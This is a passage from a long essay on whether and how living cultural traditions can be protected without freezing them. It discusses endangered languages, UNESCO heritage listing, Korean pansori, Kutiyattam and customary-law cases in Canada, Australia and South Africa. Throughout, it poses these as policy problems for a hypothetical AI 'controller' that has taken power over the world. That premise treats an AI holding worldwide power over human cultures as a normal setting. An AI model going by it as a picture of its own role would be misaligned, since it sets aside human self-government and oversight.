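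A language might have 300 speakers, 40 of them under twenty. The young speakers prefer the national language, which is the language of their friends, favourite films and future employers. If they never pass their own language on, it will probably die with them in about seventy or eighty years.

*Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992) warned that about 3,000 of the world's 6,000 languages might become extinct within a century, and that perhaps 600 were safe. Michael Krauss compared a language that children no longer learn to a species that can't reproduce, though he noted that people can sometimes revive a language, as they did with Hebrew. Ken Hale also thought a comparison with ecology "not altogether inappropriate". The phonetician Peter Ladefoged replied the same year, and linguists still argue over whether trying to save dying languages makes sense.

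Salikoko Mufwene, one of the sceptics, disputes in *A cost-and-benefit approach to language loss* that language rights exist. He explains language loss as a consequence of how speakers communicate under their social and economic conditions. On his account, the 40 young people are adapting to their conditions, and a controller that wanted a different result would have to change those conditions.

Hale's main example is Damin, a special vocabulary that the Lardil, an Aboriginal people of northern Australia, taught to men during initiation. A speaker kept the grammar of Lardil but replaced every word with one of fewer than 200 Damin words, so each Damin word had a broad meaning. Lardil has 19 pronouns, for example, but Damin had only two, one for any group that includes the speaker and one for any group that doesn't. A novice could in principle learn the whole vocabulary in a day and then express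 almost any idea. Damin also had click sounds, which otherwise occur only in African languages. A mission banned initiation in the early twentieth century, so no new speakers learned Damin, and the last fluent one died some years before Hale wrote about it.

Hale called the loss of Damin a disaster, but he did not argue for guaranteeing its survival. He wanted to secure an environment in which the Lardil could have kept using Damin, changed it or dropped it. He accepts that it might have disappeared without the mission, and says of this possibility, "That would have been their business." He says that a living tradition implies change, and he would have welcomed a new Damin based on recordings, though he insists that it would be a new tradition.

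Damin also shows what is wrong with leaving a culture alone. A controller that took power in 1960 would have found a few older men who knew Damin and a younger generation who didn't. If it had left the culture alone, the effects of the mission's ban would have continued long after the missionaries lost their power. The preferences of the 40 young people in the example might have a similar history. Krauss's list of causes of language loss includes genocide, displacement, television, and schools that force children to assimilate.

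Guaranteeing survival has the opposite fault. The controller would have to get the 40 to use the language with each other and later with their children. If payments didn't persuade them, it would have to coerce them, and then their children and grandchildren. Like any guaranteed culture, the language would fail the third test of a living tradition. If Krauss's estimate was right, the controller would be doing this in thousands of communities at once.

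To secure the conditions, the controller would first remove the penalties for speaking the language. It could pay for teachers, provide public services in the language, and stop employers from punishing people who use it. It would then wait, perhaps for 20 years, and see which language the young speakers chose. If they still preferred the national language, it would let the smaller one fall out of use.

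The controller could at least record the language thoroughly first. Krauss called for linguists to do much more recording, but according to Seifart (2018), only a few institutions responded. Seifart also reports that linguists can now record far more speech than they can transcribe. Transcription should be easy for an AI controller. Good records would make the loss less final, although anyone who revived the language later would face Hale's problem of starting a new tradition.

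The controller would also need to work out which languages need help. *Deprived Endangered and Dying Languages* notes that many African languages exist alongside a more powerful one, such as Swahili or English, and argues that calling all of them endangered would hide the difference between dying languages and merely disadvantaged ones. A large number of speakers can also be misleading. In *Resisting Language Loss*, Hale reports that Navajo, usually cited as the safest Indigenous language of North America, had more speakers than ever, but also more Navajo people who didn't speak it.

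### When the members ask for protection

Taylor's defenders have a good answer to Habermas when a culture's own members want protection against a larger neighbour. Habermas emphasises each person's freedom to accept or reject the culture, but nobody can keep a language alive alone, so people's free choices can add up to a result that none of them wanted.

Suppose that 1,000 families speak a small language. Each family would gain 3 units of benefit from sending its children to school in the neighbour's language, and each values the survival of its own language at 10 units. Each family that switches lowers the language's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. A family that switches gains 3 units and loses only 0.01, so it switches. If all 1,000 families reason this way, the language dies, and each family gains 3 units but loses 10, leaving it 7 units worse off even though every family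 chose freely.

A school law like Quebec's could prevent this. It would restrict the families' choices, but they would have good reason to vote for it. If they valued the survival of their language at only 2 units, they would be better off switching and should vote against the law. A controller could hold a ballot to find out which case it was dealing with, then enforce the result.

A small culture would need this kind of protection even in peacetime. A controller can stop a large neighbour from invading, but the neighbour will still have more jobs, films and people to talk to.

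Habermas could probably accept some rules of this kind, since he supports self-administration for minorities. Appiah is harder to satisfy because he thinks that requiring people who are "ethnically" French-speaking to educate their children in French goes too far, and a vote by the parents wouldn't remove his worry about the children. One remedy would be for the law to lapse after a fixed period unless the members renewed it, much as the Canadian override does, so that each generation could vote once it had grown up. The law would then protect the language only as long as its speakers kept renewing it.

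The ballot can also leave some families worse off. If 550 families value the language at 10 units and the other 450 don't care about it, the law passes and each of the 450 loses 3 units. The rights Taylor treats as fundamental would protect them from the worst abuses, and they should at least be free to leave. The controller would still have to decide who gets a vote, a problem that also arises under UNESCO's heritage conventions. Quebec's school law applied to immigrants who had no part in passing it, and a ballot limited to long-established French-speaking families would have excluded many of the people the law bound.

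## What heritage protection does to the practices it lists

Governments have already tried to protect living practices without freezing them. In 2003 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage, which covers songs, rituals, crafts, festivals and other things people do rather than build. By 2018 more than 90% of UNESCO's members had joined it. The convention isn't backed by an army, so its protection is far gentler than an AI controller's would be. If it still freezes the practices it covers, a controller would have serious trouble avoiding the same result.

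### A definition that allows for change

UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018) define intangible heritage as practices, knowledge and skills that communities recognise as part of their heritage. This heritage is "constantly recreated by communities and groups" as their surroundings and history change. Safeguarding means "measures aimed at ensuring the viability" of the heritage, such as research, recording, teaching and revival. The treaty excludes practices that conflict with human rights, mutual respect among communities or sustainable development.

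*Safeguarding Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2007), by Richard Kurin, who directed the Smithsonian Institution's folklife centre and attended the meetings that drafted the treaty, describes how UNESCO's approach changed. The older approach treated folklore as something that scholars could keep in archives. Under the treaty, a song is safe only while the people who regard it as theirs go on singing it. Tapes, transcriptions and museum displays don't count. A controller therefore couldn't satisfy this definition by recording every culture perfectly and then letting them die.

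Kurin also reads the treaty as letting the community, rather than governments or scholars, judge which version of a practice is correct. On this reading, the treaty does well on the first test of a living tradition, which is who may revise it. It also partly answers Habermas's objection that cultures are not species to be conserved.

### From nomination to listing

The procedures for protecting heritage are less flexible than its definition. Suppose a fishing town blesses its boats every spring. Some families sing on the quay, and others hold a drunken rowing race that the priest dislikes.

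Protection starts with a description. Every government that joins the treaty must inventory the heritage on its territory, which Kurin calls the only definite action the treaty requires. Somebody has to write down what the blessing consists of and decide whether the race is part of it or just happens on the same day.

Next, somebody has to speak for the town. Only a government can nominate a practice for the international lists, though it must show that the community took part as widely as possible and gave its free, prior and informed consent. In practice, an official has to work with people who answer letters, which probably includes the boat owners' association but may not include the rowers. A family that objects to the association's version has no right to submit its own.

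The file then goes to twelve evaluators, six experts and six non-governmental organisations, and finally to a committee of 24 governments. The committee can list the practice, turn it down or ask for more information. There are two main lists, one for practices in urgent need of help and a Representative List meant to show the variety of the world's heritage.

If the town joins the Representative List, it gains publicity and probably some visitors. Its government has also promised measures to protect the blessing, possibly including money. UNESCO has a fund too, but gives priority to urgent cases. In its rules, UNESCO warns against excessive commercialisation, against presenting people as though they took no part in modern life, and against commercial use that distorts what a practice means to its community. These warnings are sensible, but local café owners have little reason to read them.

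Finally, the government reports to UNESCO on what it has done. The committee must remove an entry that no longer meets the criteria. A government has to submit a new nomination to extend an entry to another community, and has to make a request even to change the entry's name. The town could move the race to June without asking anyone, but the national government would have to file paperwork to correct the race's international description.

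Heritage protection involves very little force. Foster (2015) points out in *UNESCO on the Ground* that a government neglecting its heritage technically breaks international law, but the treaty sets no penalty. Any effect on the town's blessing therefore has to come through money, prestige and administration.

### The criticisms

In *Theorizing Heritage*, the folklorist Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett (1995) argued that heritage is a new way of producing culture in the present, though it draws on the past. In a later article, quoted by Alivizatou (2023) in *Intangible heritage, from safeguarding anxiety to sustainable futures*, she added that heritage programmes "change the relationship of people to what they do". The singers on the quay, for example, still bless boats, but they now also present the blessing as heritage to an audience that includes themselves.

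Calling a practice heritage affects how people judge changes to it. In Iceland, organised competitions in football and in glíma, a local form of wrestling, both began in the early twentieth century. Icelanders treat glíma as heritage and football as a modern sport, so a change in glíma's rules can look like damage to the past in a way that a change in football's rules does not.

Foster finds a related paradox in UNESCO's Representative List. A representative festival should be typical, but it stops being typical once UNESCO lists it but not the festivals in neighbouring towns.

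Another folklorist, Valdimar Hafstein, is more worried about who ends up in charge. In a passage Alivizatou quotes, he calls safeguarding "dispossession by another name" because local people hand control of their practices to experts, councils and administrators. He sees it as a form of government in which people learn to think of themselves as a community with a heritage, and officials can then act on them through that heritage. This seems too strong as a description of every listing, and Kurin reports that Hafstein himself credits the treaty with treating communities as an alternative source of power to the state. But Alivizatou, who has studied these programmes for two decades, agrees that participation can become a hollow word where one side is much more powerful, and an AI controller would be much more powerful than everybody else.

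In a 2004 article, Kurin called the duty to ensure viability unrealistic, because culture changes and coercion cannot stop it from changing. He preferred to help practitioners without steering the result, which is close to the policy of securing the conditions for a culture and accepting what its members do with them.

He has seen this work on a small scale at the Smithsonian's annual folklife festival, where craftspeople have earned millions of dollars from their weaving, pottery and carving. Many developed new products as a result. Customers don't need an official definition of a basket to buy one they like. But tourists can be very conservative about what they buy, so markets can also keep a craft from changing.

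Despite all this, Kurin supported the treaty. He doubted it could do what it promised, but he had nothing better to suggest, and he thought the social and economic pressures on small traditions were no more natural than an attempt to resist them.

The most recent of these criticisms concerns what heritage is for. *Will Heritage Save Us?* (Bortolotto, 2025) draws on about twenty years of observing the treaty's meetings. The international lists now hold more than 700 items, from Turkish whistled language to Congolese rumba. Bortolotto argues that listing helps define what counts as heritage. New entries increasingly involve water management, health care or social inclusion, because UNESCO has tied heritage to the United Nations' development goals. A retired official told Bortolotto that without this link there would be no funding.

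A controller would find similar pressure hard to resist. UNESCO's rules already include a section on heritage that helps to prevent disputes and restore peace, and a controller that had promised both peace and diversity would naturally favor such practices. It would be less inclined to favor the protest songs and epics of struggle that Kurin lists as important parts of living heritage. It might come to value a harvest festival mainly because people who dance together riot less. The festival's protection would then depend on the controller's reasons for valuing it, even if the dancers continued for reasons of their own.

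### Two listed arts

Janelli (2016), in a review of *UNESCO on the Ground*, noted that critics have written more about how UNESCO chooses practices than about what happens to them afterwards. The histories of two performing arts offer some evidence of what happens, though national policy affected both at least as much as UNESCO did.

Pansori is Korean sung storytelling, performed by one singer and one drummer for up to eight hours. Singers used to improvise, and a great one would add passages that later singers adopted. By the mid-twentieth century pansori was losing its audience. South Korea put it on a national heritage list in 1964 and began to pay selected masters to perform and teach. For decades, official policy was that masters should pass on their art in its "original form". UNESCO also recognized pansori in 2003.

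The money helped to revive pansori. But UNESCO acknowledges that the art has lost much of its spontaneity, and attributes the loss to the preservation effort itself. Written versions of the stories multiplied and left less room for invention. Few singers can now improvise well, and audiences have become less receptive when they try. Korean musicians disparagingly call a student's exact copy of a teacher's version "photographic singing".

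Official listing is probably only part of the explanation. Recordings and music schools encourage exact copying in many countries, even where no ministry is involved, and without state support very few pansori singers might have remained. South Korea has also recognised the problem, and a law passed in 2015 replaced "original form" with a looser standard that permits some change. Meanwhile, some of the boldest invention has happened outside the official system. The band Leenalchi, for example, had a hit in 2020 by setting a pansori story about a tiger to dance music with two bass guitars.

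Kutiyattam, a form of Sanskrit theatre from Kerala in southern India, fared rather better. Members of a few hereditary temple castes had performed it for centuries inside Hindu temples, where most people could not see it. As the temples lost their wealth, the performers could no longer make a living from it. In 1949 the actor Painkulam Rama Chakyar staged a performance outside the temple, which dismayed many in his community. In the 1960s he began teaching students from other castes at a public arts school.

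UNESCO recognised Kutiyattam in 2001, the first Indian art to receive the honour. Lowthorp's *Voices on the Ground* covers the next decade through interviews with more than fifty actors, actresses and drummers, and describes growing media attention and a larger role for institutions. India's national academy for the performing arts opened a centre for Kutiyattam in 2007 and supports troupes and teachers. Performers have used this attention and support to extend the repertoire as well as repeat it, and Margi Madhu, an actor from one of the hereditary families, has adapted *Macbeth*.

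Kutiyattam's performers had decided to open up the art half a century before UNESCO recognized it, so recognition brought money and attention to a renewal that was already under way. The two arts also received different kinds of support, which may partly explain the results. South Korea named particular masters as holders of particular versions, while much of the Indian money went to troupes and schools that could decide what to stage. But Kutiyattam performers who live on a state salary depend on the state's continued approval.

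### How a description becomes a standard

Outsiders need some idea of what a practice is before they can protect it. An official funding a dance needs a written account of it to know whom to pay, even though a villager who learned the dance from an aunt doesn't. Once money or prestige depends on the account, performers have a reason to match it. Their students then learn that version, and after a generation the account looks accurate because almost everyone dances that way.

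Suppose 20 troupes perform a dance in several versions, and an official file describes the version five of them use. Nobody bans the other versions, but each of the other 15 troupes has a 5% chance each year of switching to the official one so that it can apply for grants. After 30 years, each of these troupes has a 0.95^30, or about 21%, chance of not having switched, so on average about three of the 15 will still perform their own version. The officials could truthfully report that the dance is thriving and that they never told anyone how to perform it.

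Funding every version equally would remove this incentive. The funder would still have to decide what counts as a version of the dance, and the file might not cover a troupe that invented something really new.

The same thing can happen to the idea of heritage as a whole. *Intangible Cultural Heritage in Times of 'Superdiversity'* (Neyrinck, 2017) describes the inventories of Flanders (the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium) and the Netherlands, both of which Neyrinck advised on. After several years, the Flemish inventory consisted mostly of the "usual suspects", rural traditions and festivals that heritage workers already considered folk culture. The Dutch inventory, which had cultural diversity as an explicit goal from the start, attracted applications from unexpected parts of society. People in both places presumably had plenty of unusual customs, but they seem to have had different ideas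 about which ones were worth submitting.

Neyrinck also objects to the word "community", which suggests a fixed group with clear boundaries. Most people belong to several overlapping groups, and Neyrinck prefers to think of people who do something together. This would make it easier for newcomers to join a practice, but harder for a government to find someone to sign the consent form. Courts face a similar problem when the custom officials have recorded differs from the one people follow.

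### UNESCO's answer

UNESCO has taken many of these criticisms seriously. Its heritage committee, meeting in Windhoek in December 2015, endorsed twelve ethical principles, which *The Spirit of the Convention* (2016) discusses. According to the text in China Daily (2015), each community should assess the value of its own heritage, free from outside judgements of worth. Everyone should respect the "dynamic and living nature" of heritage, and concerns about authenticity should not hinder safeguarding it. UNESCO also increasingly uses the term "living heritage", which Alivizatou interprets as a sign of a lighter approach.

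The principle about authenticity is an improvement because it takes away an official's best excuse for telling singers that they are singing their own song wrong. But the principles were added to the existing system, in which governments still nominate practices, a committee decides which to list, and an entry that stops meeting the criteria must be removed.

The carnival in Aalst, a Belgian town, tested that last rule. UNESCO listed the carnival in 2010, partly for its irreverent humour. In 2019 its parade included a float with grotesque caricatures of Orthodox Jews. The town defended its right to mock everybody. That December, shortly after the mayor gave up the UNESCO title, the committee removed the carnival from the list, the first removal of its kind. The next parade, two months later, mocked Jews again.

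UNESCO had good reason to withdraw its approval, since the treaty requires mutual respect among communities. But the dispute was manageable because Aalst could leave the list. It lost a title and kept its carnival, and its residents and the Belgian courts could keep arguing about the jokes. A controller that had promised social peace couldn't end its involvement by taking a name off a list. If it decided that the floats amounted to coercion or might lead to serious unrest, it would have to stop them. And if the carnival needed the controller's protection to survive, even a threat to withdraw it might change the floats.

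### Would a better informed protector do better?

Much of what goes wrong under the treaty comes from poor information. Officials rely on a short file, a few spokespeople and a report every few years. An AI controller could observe all 20 dance troupes every week, talk to every willing dancer, and update its account each time somebody changed a step. It wouldn't need to choose one version as the representative, or to favour people who are good at filling in forms. These large improvements would probably have prevented some of the damage to pansori.

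The controller would still have to decide which changes count as a loss. Suppose it tracks a body of songs in which 1% of the remaining original material changes each year, and it raises an alarm when less than 80% of the original is left. The alarm will sound after about 22 years, even if every change was a singer's own idea and everybody liked it. If the controller instead compares the songs only with last year's, the match is always 99% and the alarm never sounds, although only about 13% of the original material remains after 200 years. The controller has the same perfect data in both cases, but the data can't settle which baseline it should use, and that choice determines whether it judges the tradition healthy or nearly extinct.

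Better information could make things worse. Under UNESCO's rules, the fishing town can change its rowing race and officials may not notice for years, which gives people time to find out whether they like the change. A controller with a strict standard would notice at the first rehearsal, before people had that time. People who knew it was measuring their festival might also begin to perform for the measurement. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

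The controller could avoid much of this by looking at why a practice is changing instead of how much. If a choir shrinks from 60 singers to 20 because a landlord has tripled the rent on its hall, the controller could pay the difference without judging the songs. If the other 40 singers left to play football instead, it could choose not to intervene.

Many cases would be less clear. A singer may have left both for better wages and because the village school had made the old songs embarrassing, and the controller would have to decide which of these reasons warranted its help. It should ask the singers, but the 20 who stayed and the 40 who left might well give different answers.

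## What courts do when they must define a tradition

A controller that lets each culture live by its own rules will eventually have to say what those rules are. Suppose a man dies, and his widow and his brother both claim his field, each citing the custom of the same people. To respect that custom, the controller must decide which of them has described it correctly. Judges have made decisions like this for well over a century, with mixed results.

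### How colonial officials found custom

The best-known account of the early results is the historian Terence Ranger's chapter in *The Invention of Tradition*. Ranger describes nineteenth-century African societies as loose and competitive. People belonged to several overlapping groups, moved between chiefs, and argued about what custom required. Colonial officials expected to find tribes with fixed laws that had hardly changed in centuries. Such laws were also useful to them, because ruling through chiefs and custom cost much less than ruling directly.

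Officials mostly asked chiefs and older men what the custom was. These men had good reason to describe customs that favoured themselves, especially when wages were making the young more independent. According to Ranger, elders appealed to tradition against the young, men against women, paramount chiefs against their subjects, and settled groups against newcomers. Officials wrote the answers down and courts enforced them as ancient law, so a claim that an elder might have lost in an argument in 1890 could be legally enforceable by 1930.

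Ranger later decided that "invention" was too strong a word because it implied that Europeans had created custom by themselves, when Africans had argued over it and reshaped it throughout. This makes the history more worrying for a controller, because the colonial versions of custom were partly true and some people in each community wanted to keep them.

*Custom Versus Customary Law* (Osman, 2024) describes how the South African state used customary law to control the Black population. Lawyers there now distinguish *official* customary law, the version in statutes, precedents and textbooks, from *living* customary law, which is what people actually practise. The two often overlap, but they can differ greatly. Osman cites a 1978 study by the anthropologist John Comaroff of how the Tshidi, a Tswana chiefdom, chose their chiefs. The Tshidi had well-defined succession rules, but if those rules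 had determined who became chief, 80% of the successions would have been anomalies. The Tshidi accepted them anyway. A controller that recorded the rules perfectly and then enforced them would have overruled the Tshidi in those cases.

### Salmon and timber in Canada

Canada's constitution has protected existing Aboriginal rights since 1982, but it doesn't list them. The main test for identifying them comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Van der Peet (D.M.)* (1996). Dorothy Van der Peet, a Stó:lō woman from British Columbia, had sold ten salmon for $50. The fish had been caught under a licence that allowed fishing for food but not for sale, but she argued that selling them was an Aboriginal right.

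The majority held that an activity qualifies only if it belongs to a practice, custom or tradition that was integral to the group's distinctive culture before contact with Europeans. The Stó:lō had traded fish before then, but Van der Peet lost because the trade had not been important enough to count as integral, as the Centre for First Nations Governance explains in its summary, *R. v. Van der Peet*.

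Under the test, only practices that existed before Europeans arrived can become rights. The court accepts that an old practice can take a modern form, so a right to fish doesn't require a bark canoe. *R v. Van der Peet*, a guide from RAVEN, a charity that funds Indigenous legal cases, includes the court's rule that European influence disqualifies a practice only if the practice is integral to the culture solely because of that influence. A people that built a new way of life around trade with the newcomers would therefore get no protection for it, even though this is the kind of response one would expect from a living tradition.

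Two judges dissented. Claire L'Heureux-Dubé objected that the test isolates parts of a culture from the rest. She would have accepted a practice that had mattered to a community for a substantial period, perhaps 20 to 50 years, even if it began after contact. Beverley McLachlin warned that people would have different ideas of what is distinctive. Outside the court, critics complained of "frozen rights". Russel Barsh and James Youngblood Henderson wrote that judges had come to treat culture as "a fixed inventory of traits". They added that the Mi'kmaq language has no exact equivalent of "culture", and that its nearest expressions describe things people do, such as keeping up their language.

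McLachlin was chief justice by the time the Supreme Court of Canada decided *R. v. Sappier; R. v. Gray* (2006), which discusses these criticisms at length. Officials had charged two Maliseet men and a Mi'kmaq man with taking timber from public land. The Maliseet men wanted it for a house and community firewood, and the Mi'kmaq man wanted to make furniture. One trial judge had rejected the claim to an Aboriginal right because any society living in those forests would have used wood. That reasoning would give a practice less protection the more a people depended on it.

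The Supreme Court disagreed, and all three men won. It said that culture means a people's whole way of life, including how they survive, and that a practice need not lie at the core of their identity. A right to gather wood for temporary shelters could also become a right to cut wood by modern means for a modern house.

The new right had some odd limits. A Maliseet man may build a house from the logs but may not sell them to pay for one. Justice Ian Binnie thought people should at least be able to barter or sell wood within their own community, since Aboriginal communities had divided up their work long before contact. The court also kept the cut-off date. Its ruling made the list of protected practices more generous but gave communities no power to add to it.

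### The Yorta Yorta and the 1881 petition

Australian courts have faced a similar problem over native title, the rights to land and waters under Indigenous law that survived the British claim to sovereignty. The leading case on continuity is the High Court of Australia's *Members of the Yorta Yorta Aboriginal Community v Victoria* (2002). The Yorta Yorta claimed public land and waters around the Murray River, where Britain had claimed sovereignty in 1788. The trial took 114 days, and 201 witnesses gave evidence.

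The trial judge thought the most credible source on the original customs was Edward Curr, a settler who had lived in the area from 1841 to 1851 and published his books more than 30 years later. He gave less weight to what the claimants' families had passed down. He also relied heavily on an 1881 petition in which 42 Aboriginal people, many of them connected with a local mission, told the governor that the government and white settlers had taken all their land, and asked for some to farm. The judge took this as evidence that they had stopped observing their traditional laws by then, and concluded that their descendants were making genuine efforts to revive a lost culture.

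The Yorta Yorta lost in the High Court by five votes to two. Under the lead judgment, customs can adapt, but people must have observed them "substantially uninterrupted" since 1788. The reasons for an interruption matter only as evidence of whether one occurred. The mission had suppressed Aboriginal languages and traditional practices, but that couldn't excuse a gap, and a later revival couldn't repair one. The Ise shrine, with its long wartime gap, would have trouble passing this test, and spoken Hebrew, as a revival, would fail it.

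Part of the court's reasoning would suit a controller. The judges held that no parallel law-making system could exist in the territory once Britain had asserted sovereignty, so any native title right had to originate in older law. A controller could apply the same rule from the day it took power. Each people would keep the customs it had on that day, with some room to adapt them, but could create no new rights. Strelein, in *Members of the Yorta Yorta Aboriginal Community v Victoria*, criticises the court for trying to disavow any continuing authority within Indigenous societies.

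The lead judgment also defines a society as a body of people united by observing a set of laws and customs. If the people stop observing those laws and customs, the society ends, and anyone who takes them up again belongs to a new one. Under this definition, a people could hardly repeal its own laws and remain the same society.

The dissenting judges, Mary Gaudron and Michael Kirby, would mainly have asked whether there had always been people who recognised each other as members. They wrote that communities can disperse and regroup, and that a changed practice is still traditional if people changed it in line with their shared values or customs. Their example was the Yorta Yorta's reburial of remains that scientists and others had taken from burial sites. The trial judge had said this practice didn't come from the original inhabitants. But people had no need for such a practice until others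 took the remains, and the dissenters thought he should have asked whether it grew out of older customs. Their approach seems much better suited to a living tradition. It resembles Kymlicka's view that a culture can survive a complete change of character.

### A woman chief in Limpopo

The Valoyi, a community in northern South Africa, allowed only men to be chief. When their chief died in 1968 without a son, the post went to his brother instead of his daughter, Phillia Shilubana. In 1996 the royal family decided that she should succeed her uncle, because the new constitution guaranteed equality. The Equal Rights Trust's *South African Constitutional Court Protects Customary Law's Development towards Gender Equality* (2008) reports that the uncle died in 2001 and that his eldest son disputed the decision.

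Two courts sided with the son. According to the legal blog Constitutionally Speaking, they focused on the community's long-held traditions and ignored its right to develop them. The Constitutional Court unanimously reversed them in *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008), allowing Shilubana to become chief at 66, as the Mail & Guardian reported in *Court recognises right of woman to be chief of her tribe* (2008).

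Before this ruling, the higher courts generally enforced a custom only if it was long-established, reasonable, uniformly observed and certain. A newly changed custom would fail at least two of those requirements. The Constitutional Court rejected this test. It told judges to consider both past practice and the community's right to develop its own law, and to balance that right against legal certainty, people's existing rights and the constitution.

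This approach handles the question of who may revise a practice far better than the Canadian and Australian tests do. But the comparison is a little unfair. The Yorta Yorta were claiming land and Van der Peet wanted an exemption from fishing rules, so other people stood to lose something. Nobody outside the Valoyi lost anything when Shilubana became chief. Courts can more easily accept an internal change like that than let a community give itself new rights to a river, which would alarm everyone downstream.

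The South African approach also makes it harder for lawyers to predict rulings. Osman compares two cases from 1998, both about lobolo, the property that a groom's family gives to the bride's. In *Hlophe v Mahlalela*, the court doubted a government-appointed expert on Swazi custom, herself a chief's daughter, because she didn't separate Swazi culture from Swazi law. In *Mabena v Letsoalo*, the court had to decide whether a bride's mother could negotiate the lobolo, which is normally the father's role. It ruled that she could, relying on some literature and a single witness, even though the witness had testified that customs differ from one person to the next.

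Osman thinks the judges were really asking whether a custom protected people's rights, and defends this as a pragmatic approach. In *MM v MN* (2013), the Constitutional Court had to decide whether a Tsonga man needed his first wife's consent to marry again. In their affidavits, some witnesses said that he did, some that he didn't, and some that she might be persuaded. The court found that he had to inform her, but didn't explain why it preferred that version. It then developed Tsonga law to require her consent, for the sake of women's dignity and equality.

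That is a good result for Tsonga wives, but as a general method it would give a controller enormous influence. South African communities can change their customs fairly freely if the changes bring them closer to the constitution, but courts would probably resist a change from accepting women chiefs to banning them. If a controller "developed" every custom on Earth towards its own values, the world's cultures would grow steadily more alike while keeping their old names.

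### Why judges prefer a fixed version

These judges preferred the fixed version of a tradition for practical reasons, not because they wanted to stop a culture from changing. The first reason was that a fixed version is easier to prove. South African courts may accept a customary rule without hearing evidence only if they can establish it readily and with sufficient certainty. As Osman notes, only written versions can easily meet that standard, so the official law has an advantage over the living law before the case begins. Curr's books had a similar advantage over the Yorta Yorta's family memories, although the High Court denied that writing is inherently better evidence than speech.

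People also plan around rules. A bride wants to know before the wedding whether her marriage will be valid, and a lender who takes a field as security wants to know who owns it. Once a court has ruled, later courts tend to follow the ruling, even if the evidence for it was thin. The ruling then becomes part of the official law, while people's practice continues to change.

The legal scholar Janine Ubink, whose work Osman discusses, points out that judges can't avoid this by choosing a better threshold. Any passing deviation can become law if they recognise new practices quickly, but waiting for a practice to settle holds back the change. Imagine a people among whom only sons inherit land, until 5% of families start leaving land to daughters too. The share then grows by two percentage points a year. A court that follows the majority will enforce the old rule for about 22 years. If it also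 requires the new practice to have had majority support for 20 years, it will wait more than 42 years, by which time 90% of families will be breaking the customary law. Reformers will lose every lawsuit until then, which might well slow the change further.

### Whose word counts

Each of these cases depended on somebody's account of a tradition. Colonial officials relied on senior men. The Yorta Yorta trial judge relied on a settler's account and on a petition that a missionary had almost certainly helped to write. In the Canadian timber cases, the key witness was Gilbert Sewell, a Mi'kmaq elder and historian, and the government didn't try to contradict his evidence on the uses of wood.

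In the Valoyi case, the royal family and other traditional authorities made the decision, not the community as a whole. *Women traditional leaders* (2008), an article in the Mail & Guardian, observes that the ruling affirms the royal family's role in interpreting social change. This time the family favoured equality. If it had refused a woman chief when most Valoyi women wanted one, those women would have had to rely on the constitution, because the ruling gave them no clear way to speak for Valoyi custom themselves.

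## Contact and borrowing between cultures

Most living traditions take in ideas from elsewhere, as the Valoyi did when they followed the national constitution in choosing a woman as chief. A controller trying to keep cultures both varied and lively therefore risks leaving them short of new ideas if it keeps them apart, and letting them become much the same if they mix freely.

### Lévi-Strauss's paradox

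The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss argued in *Race et Histoire* (1952), a booklet he wrote for UNESCO's campaign against racism, that no culture progresses very far alone. He compared cultures to gamblers, each waiting for a long sequence to come up at roulette. One gambler could wait a lifetime, but several who play at different wheels and pool their results will complete the sequence much sooner. He thought Renaissance Europe did well because it brought together Greek, Roman, Germanic, Arab and Chinese contributions.

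Cultures that collaborate grow more alike, so they have less and less to offer each other. Lévi-Strauss thought that societies had delayed this by creating new internal differences, such as social classes, or by bringing in new partners, often through conquest. A worldwide controller could not bring in new partners, because no society would be outside its control.

He concluded that the world should save diversity itself, not the forms that one period had given it. This would allow new cultures to replace old ones.

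By 1971 Lévi-Strauss was more worried about contact between cultures. In *Race and Culture*, his second UNESCO lecture, he argued that creative people need to be a little deaf to the values of others. The blog post *Claude Lévi-Strauss. The refusal to collaborate* (2010) treats this passage as part of a largely forgotten stage of his thought. He said the great creative periods were those in which distant partners could stimulate each other, but not so often or so quickly that their differences wore away. El Correo de la UNESCO (2008), the Spanish edition of UNESCO's magazine, reprints his remark that we are probably deluding ourselves if we expect equality and fraternity to prevail one day without endangering diversity. The lecture caused a scandal at UNESCO, which republished it some decades later.

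Lévi-Strauss was more hopeful in his address for UNESCO's sixtieth anniversary, published as *Unesco at 60* (2007). He still thought that cultures, roughly like species, become distinct through long relative isolation and limited exchange. But he also recalled International Gothic, a style of painting that spread across Europe through trade between about 1375 and 1450, until experts could hardly tell where a picture came from. The Flemish and Italian schools then developed from this uniform style and became very different from each other while staying in contact. Lévi-Strauss was right not to draw a general law from this, since it is only one example from one art.

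His defence of distance would pose a problem for a controller that had promised social peace, because people who are deaf to their neighbours' values may also despise them. But more contact doesn't reliably solve this. Rob van der Laarse describes *Whose Is This Song?* (2003), a documentary by a Bulgarian filmmaker that began when friends from several Balkan countries heard a tune at dinner and each claimed it as their own. The filmmaker travelled around the region playing people foreign versions of "their" song, and received death threats in Serbia after playing the Bosnian one.

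### Villages on a grid

In 1997, the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a computer model to explore why people still differ if they grow more alike whenever they interact. The model contains only neighbours who copy each other, with no wars, governments or inventions.

Each agent is like a village with a fixed place on a square grid. Its culture is a list of features, such as language or dress, and each feature has one of several possible traits, written as a digit. At each step the computer picks a village and one of its neighbours at random. They interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they agree. If they interact, the first village copies its neighbour's trait for one feature on which they differ.

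Here are three villages in a row, with five features each:

| Village | Language | Religion | Dress | Food | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Middle | 8 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| South | 1 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

North and Middle share two features out of five, so they have a 40% chance of interacting when they meet. If North copies Middle's dress, they share three features and the chance rises to 60%. After the next copy it is 80%. On average, they become identical after 1/0.4 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.8, or about 5.4, meetings. South shares no features with Middle, so they never interact, and the row ends up with two cultures.

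Small accidents can change this outcome. If North had started with South's music (trait 4), Middle might have copied it from North. Middle and South would then have had one trait in common and a 20% chance of interacting, and all three villages could eventually have merged. But if North had copied Middle's music first, Middle could no longer have picked up South's music from North, and the border between Middle and South would have closed for good.

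The same thing happens on larger grids. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* explains that change always stops eventually, once every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. The online tutorial *Model 10* shows a run with 100 agents, five features and ten possible traits for each feature. After 100,000 steps, 97 agents had the culture 02696 and three in a corner had 86932, which differs on every feature.

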